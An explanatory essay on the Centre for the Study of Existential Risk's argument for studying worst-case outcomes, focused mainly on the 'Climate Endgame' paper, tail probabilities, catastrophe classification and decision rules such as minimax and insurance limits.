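# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's case for studying worst cases, in climate change and AI

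## What is worst-case assessment, and how did CSER come to it?

Worst-case assessment is the study of the most harmful outcomes that a danger could plausibly produce, including unlikely ones. It differs from reporting a central estimate, such as a median or best guess, which falls in the middle of the range of likely outcomes. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, has argued for studying worst cases across very different dangers. In "Climate Endgame" (2022), Luke Kemp of CSER and ten co-authors argued that climate assessment neglects the outcomes that matter most. CSER researchers have also written about worst cases in artificial intelligence.

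### What a central estimate leaves out

Take two invented risks, A and B, with the following chances of killing people worldwide.

| Deaths | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 million | 50% | 50% |
| 2 million | 25% | 24% |
| 1 billion | 0% | 1% |

The median is one million deaths for both. Adding error bars doesn't help much: a range covering the middle 90% of the probability runs from 500,000 to 2 million deaths in either case. The averages, though, are far apart. A kills 1.125 million people on average and B about 11.1 million, and 10 million of B's average comes from the bottom row alone. A billion deaths is also more than a tenth of the world's population, which on one common threshold makes B a global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of worldwide catastrophe with mass loss of life. (Some authors set the threshold at 25%.)

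That bottom row is B's tail, the unlikely outcomes at the bad end of its probability distribution. How much a tail matters depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the outcomes get worse. Suppose a harm has a 2.3% chance of exceeding size 2 on some scale. If it follows a standard bell curve, the chance of exceeding 4 is about 1 in 32,000, and the chance of exceeding 6 is about 1 in a billion. Suppose instead that each doubling in size divides the chance by four, which is a simple case of a power law. Then the chance of exceeding 4 is about 1 in 175, and the chance of exceeding 6 is about 1 in 400. The power law has a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes are more probable than under a bell curve. An analyst who wrongly assumed a bell curve here could be roughly right about ordinary years but underestimate the chance of exceeding 6 by a factor of more than two million.

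Climate physics gives at least one reason to expect the range of possible warming to extend further above the central estimate than below it. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by roughly 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. But warming adds water vapour to the air and melts ice, and both cause further warming. If each degree of warming causes a further *f* degrees, the total is 1.2/(1 − *f*). With *f* at 0.6, that is 3 °C. If the true value of *f* is 0.2 lower, the total falls by 1 °C to 2 °C, but if it is 0.2 higher, the total rises by 3 °C to 6 °C.

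All of this arithmetic depends on knowing the probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities, so nobody can fill in the 1% in the table or compute an average. An analyst can still work out, step by step, how a catastrophe might happen, and look for precautions that would help in several versions of it. CSER attempted this in its 2018 framework.

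### The IPCC and its emissions scenarios

In climate change, the assessments at issue are mostly those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body. Its mission, according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*, is to supply governments with scientific information for climate policy. The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. Volunteer scientists carry out the reviews in three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Each group also drafts a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member governments must reach consensus on its wording line by line, with the scientists in the room to keep it consistent with the full report.

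Much of the work the IPCC reviews starts from emissions scenarios, which are assumed paths of future greenhouse gas emissions, not forecasts. According to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, modellers use a handful of scenarios that span a wide range of plausible outcomes because no one knows how the future will unfold. In the label SSP3-7.0, "SSP3" is a storyline of rivalry between nations, and 7.0 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. SSP5-8.5, whose predecessor was RCP8.5, combines fast growth driven by fossil fuels with 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating.

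The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science gave best estimates of 3.6 °C of warming under SSP3-7.0 and 4.4 °C under SSP5-8.5 for the last two decades of this century, relative to the late nineteenth century. Under the intermediate emissions scenario, SSP2-4.5, the best estimate was 2.7 °C, but the "very likely" range went up to 3.5 °C. High-end warming, meaning 3 °C or more by 2100, could therefore result from moderate emissions if the climate responds strongly to them. The scenarios don't estimate how many people such warming would kill.

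In April 2026, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues published a new set of emission scenarios for the IPCC's seventh assessment, which is due in 2028 or 2029 according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), quote their verdict that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of "Climate Endgame", also counts SSP3-7.0 among the scenarios judged implausible, though the sentence that Hausfather and colleagues quote names only SSP5-8.5. Pielke reports that the highest new scenario has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5. Even with these lower emissions, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 because of uncertainty about how the climate responds, according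 to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The University of Cambridge announced the proposal for CSER in November 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had co-founded Skype. They wanted to study technologies that might pose "extinction-level" risks, and the announcement listed extreme climate change and AI alongside biotechnology and nanotechnology. Concern about AI had brought Price and Tallinn together. Tallinn had told Price that in pessimistic moments he considered an accident involving AI a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer.

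Price gave two reasons for the centre that recur in CSER's later work. The first was that nobody could predict with certainty what advanced AI would do, and so much was at stake that the risk needed to be better understood. The second was that some of these dangers sound like science fiction, and Price thought it a further danger if serious researchers avoided them for that reason. Neither argument shows that any particular catastrophe is likely, and Price did not claim that it did. The aim was to devote a little intellectual effort to "shifting some probability from bad outcomes to good ones".

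Existential risk, the term in the centre's name, is a narrower category than global catastrophe. In an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, defined an existential risk as a threat that might wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential to flourish. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered what it had lost. CSER studies both, and according to its *About us* page, it aims to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse".

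CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. Since November 2023 the centre has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER's previous director, Matthew Connelly, left for Columbia University. The advertisement for his successor, *Director (Fixed term)*, offered one year initially, with a permanent post depending partly on the success of a new master's degree in global risk and resilience. The current director is S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and who came from the University of Helsinki in March 2025, according to the institute's profile, *Sonja Amadae*. The master's degree has since admitted its first class of about 30 students from 14 countries, and CSER plans to admit its first doctoral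 students in autumn 2027, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026).

Most research centres in this area focus on one danger. CSER studies several together because, Amadae told Physics Today, a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter can all cause food shortages, so a single measure may protect against all of them. CSER researchers had developed a method based on this observation eight years earlier.

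### Sorting catastrophes by how they happen

Avin, Wintle and four colleagues, including Rees and Ó hÉigeartaigh, set out the method in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (*Futures*, 2018). Earlier researchers had mostly traced the path from triggering event to mass death for one danger at a time. Avin and colleagues instead broke each path into three components, to compare paths with different starting points.

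One component is the critical system that the danger disrupts, which the authors define as a system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They sort these systems into seven groups, from lowest to highest: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and "sociotechnological", the last of which includes food supply, health care and utilities. The higher systems depend on the lower ones. Failure in the highest group can still be deadly, because food and health systems sustain the present population size, and losing them could set off social unrest that does more harm than the original breakdown.

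Another component is the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world. Without one, a regional crop failure is a disaster but falls far short of a global catastrophe. Some mechanisms are natural, like winds and ocean currents, and others are human-built networks, such as air travel and the internet. The paper also counts replicators, things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and even ideologies. Mechanisms can combine, as when a pathogen spreads through air travel.

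The remaining component, the failure to prevent or mitigate the harm, concerns people and institutions rather than natural science. Avin and colleagues place these failures at four levels: individuals, relations between individuals, institutions, and whatever lies beyond any one institution, such as international cooperation. Their example is the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the authorities supervising the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Fukushima was a local disaster from which people could learn, but Avin and colleagues argue that ordinary disaster response, which stresses recovery and compensation, is inadequate for threats that allow little time to react and no second chance.

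An asteroid strike shows how the components fit together. Prevention fails because nobody has the technology to deflect a large asteroid heading for the Earth. The impact throws up dust that spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for so long that harvests fail and the food system breaks down beyond people's power to compensate. Breaking this chain at any point would change the outcome, though an analyst who thought only about asteroids would probably stop at deflection. A working deflection mission would prevent the impact. If the dust settled quickly or stayed over one region, the strike would be terrible for people nearby, but most others could survive. If people could produce enough food without sunlight, they could avoid mass starvation even if the dust spread worldwide.

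The authors then place eight hypothetical scenarios in a grid of critical systems against spread mechanisms. The scenarios are asteroid impact, volcanic super-eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen, weaponised AI, and geoengineering termination shock (the rapid warming that could follow if people artificially cooled the planet and then abruptly stopped). Each scenario has a letter, which marks the cells where it could do damage. For example, a natural pandemic damages anatomical systems and spreads by biological replication, human networks, air and water. The cells are shaded from grey to red according to how many scenarios they contain, with red for three or more.

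Two features of the scenarios bear on what CSER did next. First, AI appears only as a weapon, although the authors also mention accidents with advanced AI in their introduction and class both dangers as "more speculative" than nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. Second, climate change has no lettered scenario of its own. It appears only as the problem that geoengineering is supposed to solve and as one possible contributor to ecosystem collapse.

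Avin and colleagues propose three uses for the classification. The most developed is finding measures that help against several risks. Asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war could all cut the sunlight reaching the ground for years, so food production that doesn't rely on photosynthesis would help after any of them. Someone might dismiss it when comparing it with asteroid deflection alone, but not after considering all three dangers. A companion grid maps six such measures, including digital resilience, nuclear disarmament and limits on human contact during a pandemic. They also wrote that how society would function under restrictions on contact needed more attention. The COVID-19 pandemic gave an answer two years later, and the 2024 reprint leaves the original text unchanged.

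The classification could also help a government facing an unfamiliar threat see which specialists it needs, because the categories roughly follow academic fields. These specialists include lawyers and psychologists, whom a team of natural scientists might overlook. The most ambitious use is to search for unknown dangers. Seven groups of systems, three groups of spread mechanisms and four levels of failure give 84 combinations, even without subdividing the groups. Researchers could start with the familiar combinations and work outward to those that nobody has examined.

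According to the headnote to the reprint, the paper has provided a framework for much of CSER's research. Its authors acknowledge its main limits. Both grids leave out failures of prevention and mitigation, which would split each scenario into many. For example, a pandemic that begins with a laboratory accident calls for different policies from one that begins with poor veterinary surveillance, yet both are classified under the same letter. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to use the grids to choose policies, because people have more control over laboratories and regulators than over the wind.

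The classification also contains no probabilities. A red cell means that at least three of the eight scenarios could do harm in that way, but all three might be extremely improbable. The colours also depend on how Avin and colleagues divided up the scenarios. They count natural and engineered pathogens separately, and merging the two would make some cells paler. They accept that a measure relevant to many risks does not automatically deserve priority, because probability, cost and effectiveness matter as well. They leave it to future work to determine how much disturbance each critical system can bear. They also write that even a complete search of the combinations would be no guarantee against "black swans", events that nobody saw coming.

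## What does "Climate Endgame" argue, and do its reasons hold?

CSER's 2018 classification had no separate scenario for climate change, which is the whole subject of *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The paper argues that warming could go well beyond the central estimate, that damage could grow faster than the temperature, and that even modest warming could set off chains of other disasters. It concludes that although nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are, they would be so bad that researchers should study them and governments should plan with them in mind. The claims about climate and society need evidence. The claim about what governments should do also needs a view on how to make decisions under uncertainty, which the paper discusses much less.

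### How likely is very high warming?

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. It equals the feedback total, 1.2/(1 − *f*). Kemp and colleagues, citing the IPCC's 2021 report, put the chance that it exceeds 4.5 °C at 18%.

That number, an 18% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C, doesn't fit the IPCC's own ranges. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues), the short version of the same report, gives a best estimate of 3 °C, a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5 °C. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so at most about 17% lies above 4 °C if the remainder falls evenly on both sides. The IPCC's "very likely" range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves about 5% above 5 °C. The chance of exceeding 4.5 °C must then lie between about 5% and 17%, because it can't be higher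 than the chance of exceeding 4 °C. A smooth curve through those two points gives roughly 9%.

The 18% probably comes from a different assessment, *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, in which Sherwood, Webb and colleagues combined studies of feedbacks such as clouds, the warming observed since industrialisation, and climates of the distant past. In Carbon Brief's *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out* (2020), members of that team put the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C at 6% to 18%. The top of the range is close to what they found when they started by treating all sensitivities as equally likely. Their best single piece of evidence against high values is the last ice age, when the world was 3 to 7 °C colder than today. A very sensitive climate should have cooled more. If this is where the 18% came from, Kemp and colleagues reported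 the pessimistic end of a range as if it were the estimate. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, repeats the number right after the IPCC ranges that contradict it.

The argument still holds after the correction, since a 9% chance of something this serious is worth worrying about. The IPCC range is also lopsided: its top is 2 °C above the best estimate, and its bottom is only 1 °C below. It is harder to tell whether the tail is fat. A bell curve matched to the upper half of the "likely" range would put the 95th percentile at about 4.7 °C, not far short of the IPCC's 5 °C, and the ranges don't describe the distribution beyond that. When Sherwood and colleagues gave many of their inputs fatter tails, their 95th percentile rose only from 4.7 to 4.9 °C.

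Sensitivity measures eventual warming, which takes centuries or longer to arrive in full, so it isn't a forecast for 2100 either. Kemp cites an estimate by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman of a roughly 10% chance of passing 6 °C if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million. The pre-industrial level was 280, so 700 is about 1.3 doublings, and reaching 6 °C would take a sensitivity of about 4.5 °C. The 10% therefore agrees well with the IPCC ranges. But this calculation gives the eventual warming, and Kemp dates it to the end of this century.

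Future carbon dioxide levels are also uncertain, even if people cut their emissions. Thawing permafrost and burning forests could release more carbon dioxide, and Kemp and colleagues point out that climate models often omit such effects. Their most dramatic example is a simulation in which a common type of low cloud breaks up at very high carbon dioxide levels, adding about 8 °C of warming. They describe such effects as largely speculative.

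### What counts as a catastrophe?

A temperature is not a death toll, and Kemp and colleagues define the two separately.

| Term in the paper | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Warming of 3 °C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100 |
| Global decimation risk | The chance of losing at least 10% of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades |
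| Global catastrophic risk | The same, with a loss of 25% |
| Extinction risk | The chance of human extinction within a given period |

With about 8 billion people alive, the 10% and 25% population thresholds correspond to 800 million and 2 billion deaths. The authors admit that these thresholds are partly arbitrary. They meant 10% to mark a loss with some precedent and 25% a loss with none. They chose 3 °C because it is well past the internationally agreed targets, because the IPCC rates all its main categories of climate risk as high or very high before that point, and because self-amplifying changes and uncertainty about impacts increase there. They avoid the term "existential risk" because nobody can judge whether humanity has lost its potential without agreeing on what that potential is.

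How quickly harm grows with temperature is disputed. If it rose with the cube of warming, for instance, 6 °C would do eight times the harm of 3 °C, and a moderate tail in the distribution of temperature would become a much longer tail in the distribution of harm. Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016), in *The risk of climate ruin*, report that the three leading economic models of the time put the loss from 4 °C of warming at only 1% to 5% of world output. They also report the standard criticism that, at high temperatures, such models depend on assumptions that no data can yet constrain. The criticism is fair, but the same lack of data means that nobody can confirm that harm rises much more steeply.

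### Four reasons for concern

Kemp and colleagues begin with history. Climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies, and in all five of the great mass extinctions. But that part may have been large or small. Kemp gives the example of Caracol, a Mayan city that went through two similar droughts. It survived one with few signs of breakdown, while the other coincided with a deep and lasting crisis, when war and inequality were already destabilizing the city. Modern trade can bring food to a place in drought, though it can also spread a shortage. Kemp and colleagues urge care in drawing lessons from premodern cases, and history can't be used to quantify the modern risk.

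Climate change could also directly trigger other disasters, such as international conflict or outbreaks of disease. Kemp and colleagues call climate change "possibly" a risk factor for conflict, especially where ethnic conflict already exists, which falls far short of showing that it could start a war between great powers.

The third reason is systemic risk, the potential for single failures to spread until a whole system fails. They spread through a risk cascade, in which one harm sets off further linked risks. In a small cascade, a cyclone might knock out the electricity supply just before a deadly heatwave. *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger one in the food crisis of 2006–2008. As prices rose, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine banned maize exports, while importing countries made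 foreign grain cheaper for their own people. These policies protected each country's own consumers but together pushed the world price up further, though they accounted for only about one-ninth of an 83% rise in the maize price.

The last reason is latent risk, which is dormant under some conditions and active under others. People might cope with a much warmer world in peacetime but be unable to rebuild in it after a nuclear war. Spraying reflective particles to cool the planet would create another latent risk, because a war or pandemic could stop the spraying and cause the termination shock listed in the CSER classification. Compared with warming without the particles, spraying might improve the typical outcome but make the worst outcome worse.

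Kemp combines several of these dangers in an imagined path to extinction. In 2075 the world is 4 °C warmer, and after a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying particles. International tension grows into a nuclear war, which stops the spraying. The survivors face a rise of 4.5 °C within decades, along with a modified smallpox virus that escaped from an abandoned laboratory. Kemp calls this speculative. A story like this can show that a path exists, but each added step makes the full sequence less likely. If six steps each had a one-in-three chance, all six would happen one time in 729. That isn't an estimate of the total risk, because there are many other possible paths. Kemp concedes that nobody knows whether climate change could lead to extinction, and that the field lacks proven methods for finding out.

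### Two billion people in extreme heat

Kemp and colleagues mapped where the average annual temperature would exceed 29 °C around 2070. Today 0.8% of the Earth's land is that hot, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast, and about 30 million people live there. They project that about 2 billion people would live in such heat by 2070.

The projection assumes the SSP3-7.0 emissions scenario and the population growth that goes with it, which accounts for part of the increase. "Climate Endgame" calls this scenario "medium-high" in one passage and "middle-of-the-road" in another, but the IPCC classes it as high, with carbon dioxide emissions roughly doubling by 2100. Pielke now considers it implausible. However, the projection involves only 2.8 °C of warming, which is below the paper's own threshold for extreme climate change. Lower emissions could cause that much warming at a later date if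 the climate responds strongly.

Two billion people is a quarter of the world's population, but the figure refers to people exposed to the heat, not killed by it. Thirty million people already live with such average temperatures. How the heat would affect the rest depends on their wealth, their work and their governments. Kemp and colleagues try to capture the political side by laying the heat map over a 2021 index of state fragility, and the overlap is striking. They call the index a rough proxy, since it measures how fragile states are now, not in 2070. According to the University of Cambridge's announcement of *Climate Endgame*, the heat would also affect two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

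### Maize harvests

The paper's most alarming number on food comes from Tigchelaar and colleagues, and Kemp and colleagues misreport it slightly. They write that four regions growing 87% of the world's maize face a 7% chance each year of maize losses above 10% at 2 °C of warming, and an 86% chance at 4 °C. Those percentages are for the four largest exporters, which supply 87% of maize exports. The four largest producers grow 68% of the world's maize, and their chances are almost the same, at 6% and 87%. For both groups, the percentages are the chance that all four countries have losses that large in the same year.

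| Chance of a loss above 10% in a given year | At 2 °C | At 4 °C |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 68.6% | 100% |
| Brazil | 38.7% | 90.5% |
| Argentina | 50.0% | 96.9% |
| Ukraine | 51.8% | 98.2% |
| All four together | 6.9% | 86.1% |

The bottom row is the product of the four above it, because Tigchelaar and colleagues assumed that the weather in one growing region is independent of the weather in another. If bad years tend to coincide, 6.9% is too low. They also assumed that nobody breeds maize to tolerate more heat, that temperatures vary from year to year as much as they do now, and that rainfall doesn't change. Better breeding would reduce the losses, but changes in rainfall could increase them. In *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events*, Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026) estimate a 52% chance of at least one drought before 2100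 that far exceeds the record for the area of maize land affected, even with intermediate emissions.

Tigchelaar and colleagues measured losses against average yields in 1999–2008. At 4 °C, average production in the United States falls by 46%, so nearly every year counts as a loss year. The 86% therefore describes permanently smaller harvests more than sudden shocks, and farmers and governments would have decades of warning. The 4 °C is also measured from the late twentieth century, when the world had already warmed by roughly half a degree. The four exporters would grow 139 million tonnes less maize than they do now, about 14% of world production and more than all current maize exports. How many people would go hungry depends on prices, food stocks, other crops and export bans, which the 86% doesn't account for.

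### The research agenda

Kemp and colleagues propose research in four areas to fill gaps of this kind. They would study the Earth's long-term state under extreme warming, including irreversible changes. Warming of 6 to 9 °C, for example, could slowly melt enough of the East Antarctic ice sheet to raise the sea by more than 40 metres. They would study how warming could lead to mass death and illness, which they expect to result mainly from famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases spread by insects and other carriers. They would investigate societal fragility, meaning how far weak institutions and poor responses could turn limited damage into a global catastrophe. Finally, they would combine the results with other dangers, such as new weapons and volcanic eruptions, in "integrated catastrophe assessments".

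For that last task, researchers could apply a standard disaster scenario to an existing model of, for example, trade or finance, and see where shortages or export bans appear. Economists built similar models to understand the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Kemp and colleagues expect this work to give a rough guide to probabilities, not precise numbers. They also call on the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change, a subject that none of its fourteen special reports up to 2022 had covered. They suggest widening a proposed report on tipping points to include it. They cite the special report on 1.5 °C of warming as a precedent, because it prompted much new research.

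### Should the worst case decide?

The paper does not separate two claims: that worst cases deserve more research, and that decisions should give them special weight. The research claim is much easier to defend. Even someone who decides purely by averages needs to know about unlikely extreme outcomes, because they can account for most of the average. The IPCC's summary already counts low-likelihood outcomes as part of risk assessment. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie criticise the paper on other grounds in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), but they agree that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios. The results could be useful without any special rule for decisions. For example, the paper suggests a "tail risk treaty", under which countries would take on stronger commitments if early-warning signs of abrupt change appeared. Such a treaty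 would first need research to identify those signs.

Kemp and colleagues support their claim about decisions with minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose policy A costs 10 but has a 5% chance of costing 300, while policy B always costs 30. A is better on average, since its average cost is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 300 = 24.5, but B is better under minimax because A could cost 300.

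B is a sensible choice here, particularly if nobody trusts the 5%. A has the better average only while the chance of disaster is below 6.9%. If experts can't agree whether the chance is 1% or 15%, we can't tell which option has the better average, but we can still use minimax, which doesn't need a probability. Kemp and colleagues recommend minimax for this reason where uncertainty is high and there are tail risks.

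If the chance of disaster falls from 5% to 0.01%, A's average cost falls to about 10.03, but minimax still picks B, at nearly three times the cost. It would pick B even if the chance were one in a billion. Someone can also change the rule's choice by thinking of a worse outcome, however unlikely. If they think of a one-in-a-million way for B to cost 301, minimax switches to A, even if A has the original 5% chance of costing nearly as much.

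Extinction causes a worse problem for minimax. If no available policy can rule it out, every policy has the same worst outcome, and minimax can't rank them. A policy that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of extinction ties with one that leaves a one-in-ten chance. Kemp and colleagues stress how hard it is to rule out the worst, so their own argument makes such a tie more likely.

They mention another rule, from the Dasgupta review of the economics of biodiversity, which ranks options by a weighted sum of their best and worst outcomes. In the example, B ranks higher if the worst outcome gets more than 6.9% of the weight. This is the same threshold as before because the weight takes the place of the probability in the sum, but people choose the weight instead of estimating it. The rule is less extreme than minimax, but it still ignores how likely the outcomes are. Between two policies that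 both leave extinction possible, it would favour the one with the better best case, even if that policy made extinction more likely.

Kemp and colleagues would bring the research into open, democratic deliberation to choose the weight. This seems right for a question about how much risk a society should accept, though it doesn't settle what weight people should choose.

Weitzman, whose work on fat tails the paper cites, offered a more useful way to think about the problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a loss of 100, and that each time the loss doubles, its chance halves. Losses of 100, 200, 400 and so on each add 1 to the average, which keeps growing as the analyst includes larger losses. With a tail this fat, a cost-benefit calculation depends mostly on where the analyst stops, among the losses we know least about. Weitzman therefore argued for treating climate policy partly as insurance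 against catastrophe. People insure their homes against fire even though the premium exceeds their average loss, because a fire could ruin them.

The case for insurance, unlike minimax, depends on how likely the loss is. Choosing B over A means paying a premium of 20 to avoid a possible extra cost of 290. At a 5% chance, the average loss avoided is 14.5, and paying 20 is reasonable. At a 0.01% chance, the average loss avoided is 0.029. The premium is about 690 times that, which is far too high for an ordinary insurance policy.

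Bettis and colleagues use the comparison with insurance to set a limit on the chance of ruin. British and European regulators require insurance companies to hold enough capital that their chance of failing within a year is at most 0.5%. In the example, policy A would break such a limit if its risk were 5% and meet it if its risk were 0.01%. A limit can also distinguish between policies that all leave extinction possible. Bettis and colleagues define "climate ruin" as 4 °C of warming and conclude that the world is running a higher risk of ruin than insurers do.

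A limit needs probabilities, however, and the ones they had were very uncertain. For total emissions of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, about one and a half times what people had emitted by 2019, the chance of passing 4 °C ranged from 0% to 41%. The comparison also depends on the period. An insurer with a 0.5% chance of failing each year has a 39% chance of failing within a century. Companies with the strong credit ratings that large reinsurers aim for typically have a 0.02% chance of failing each year, which gives a 2% chance over a century.

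## Does climate science neglect worst cases, and is it safe to stress them?

Setting a limit on the chance of ruin requires better probability estimates than anyone has, which is one reason for more research. "Climate Endgame" gives another: scientists have neglected the worst outcomes. Its evidence is largely three counts of what scientists have written. In late 2022 PNAS, which had published the paper, ran four letters in response, and Kemp and colleagues answered each one. All the letter writers supported studying climate catastrophe. Their doubts were about how much attention the subject already gets, how talk of catastrophe affects people, and which institutions should do the research.

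### The evidence for neglect

In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) counted how often each temperature in degrees Celsius appeared in the IPCC's fifth assessment and its special reports up to 2020. They compared these counts with Wagner and Weitzman's probabilities for each temperature if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million.

| Warming | Share of the probability at 700 parts per million | Share of temperature mentions |
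|---|---|---|
| 3 °C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6 °C or more | 10% | Under 1% |

More than half of all the mentions were of 1.5 °C.

The search also counted temperatures unrelated to global warming. The fifth assessment's impact report mentions 8 °C three times, once about salmon. Jehn and colleagues checked the mentions between 5 and 10 °C and found that the share referring to global air temperature ranged from none at 10 °C to 57% at 7 °C. Most of the mentions that did refer to it were about the warming since the last ice age or possible values of climate sensitivity. The IPCC therefore covered very high warming less than the table suggests.

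The probabilities are the weaker half of the comparison. They describe eventual warming, while much of the research the IPCC reviews stops at 2100. The level of 700 parts per million is also a high one to choose, because Jehn and colleagues expected stated policies and plans to lead to about 550. At 550 they still find too few mentions of high temperatures, but only when they count the special report on 1.5 °C, which governments had requested. Without that report, the mentions and the probabilities overlap.

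A follow-up study makes the special report look less important. In *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, Jehn, Kemp and colleagues (2022) ran a similar search on all the assessments from the first to the sixth. The first four gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2 °C, but the fifth and sixth shifted towards lower temperatures. In the sixth, only 14% of mentions were above 2 °C. Leaving out the special report reduced the share of mentions for 1.5 °C by only four percentage points, from 49% to 45%.

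The study attributes the shift mainly to the 2015 Paris Agreement, which made 1.5 and 2 °C international targets. The shift began with the IPCC's fifth assessment, finished a year before that agreement, but governments had already adopted the 2 °C goal in 2010. Counting mentions of a temperature also doesn't show how much its effects were studied, because a chapter on cutting emissions can mention 1.5 °C repeatedly without describing life in a world that warm. Kemp co-wrote both studies, so they aren't independent support for "Climate Endgame".

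The remaining count comes from Butler (2018), who in *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization* scored 2,143 papers on climate and health, published from 1989 to 2013, on a three-point scale. To score three, a paper had to discuss conflict, migration or famine in some detail. Only 189 did, or about 9%. (Butler prints 3.3%, probably those papers' share of citations, since at an average of 35 each they account for 3.3% of the roughly 201,000 total.) Another 72% scored one because they discussed only subjects such as heat, infectious disease or allergies.

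Butler scored papers partly on the tone of their language, which takes a good deal of judgement, and already suspected that the field had become more reluctant to discuss catastrophe. A paper could also score three without considering anything close to the death of a tenth of humanity, so 9% is a generous figure for attention to catastrophe, at least up to 2013.

### The evidence against it

Burgess and colleagues counted mentions of emissions scenarios instead of temperatures, and found that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 account for about half of the mentions in the impact reports of the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments. Pielke adds in a longer post, *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, that a Google Scholar search found about 20 studies a day using these scenarios in 2022. Burgess and colleagues consider both scenarios implausible, along with SSP3-7.0, which assumes that the world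 still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. They think scientists already spend too much time on extreme futures, and that a call for more would crowd out work on likelier ones.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answer in *Reply to Burgess et al* that a count of scenarios measures the emissions that studies assume, not how much they examine catastrophe. This is true, but the same objection applies to their own evidence, because the warming a study assumes doesn't determine whether it examines catastrophe. A study that assumes 4 °C of warming can examine only the yield of one crop, while a study that assumes 2 °C can follow a failed harvest through export bans to famine.

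Both counts can be right because they cover different words. A sentence like "under RCP8.5, yields fall by a fifth by 2050" adds only to the scenario count, while "the Paris Agreement aims for 1.5 °C" adds only to the temperature count. Studies that use RCP8.5 also often report results for the middle of the century, when even that scenario hasn't reached 3 °C. So the IPCC's impact reports can rely heavily on a very high emissions scenario and still seldom discuss a very hot world. Butler's review comes closest to counting studies of famine and war, and it is the best evidence of neglect among the three, although it is old and covers only health.

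Kemp and colleagues agree that emissions as high as SSP3-7.0 or SSP5-8.5 look unlikely. But they argue that lower emissions could produce the same temperatures if the Earth system responds more strongly than expected or if people go on emitting for longer. The IPCC's ranges give an idea of how likely the stronger response is. Burgess and colleagues offer SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high-end scenario, and the top of its "very likely" range, 3.5 °C, is just below the best estimate for SSP3-7.0, 3.6 °C. SSP2-4.5's emissions therefore have a little under a 5% chance of causing 3.6 °C of warming by the end of the century. They are even less likely to cause 4.4 °C, the best estimate for SSP5-8.5.

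Pielke's post shows how easily a central estimate can be treated as the full range. "Climate Endgame" says the world is on track for 2.1 to 3.9 °C by 2100. Pielke objects that this range relies on emissions data that end in 2015, and that newer figures from Climate Action Tracker, a research group that compares countries' policies, go no higher than 2.9 °C. The complaint about old data is fair, but 2.9 °C was the top of a range of median estimates. Unlike the 3.9 °C figure, it left out the chance that the climate responds more strongly than the median.

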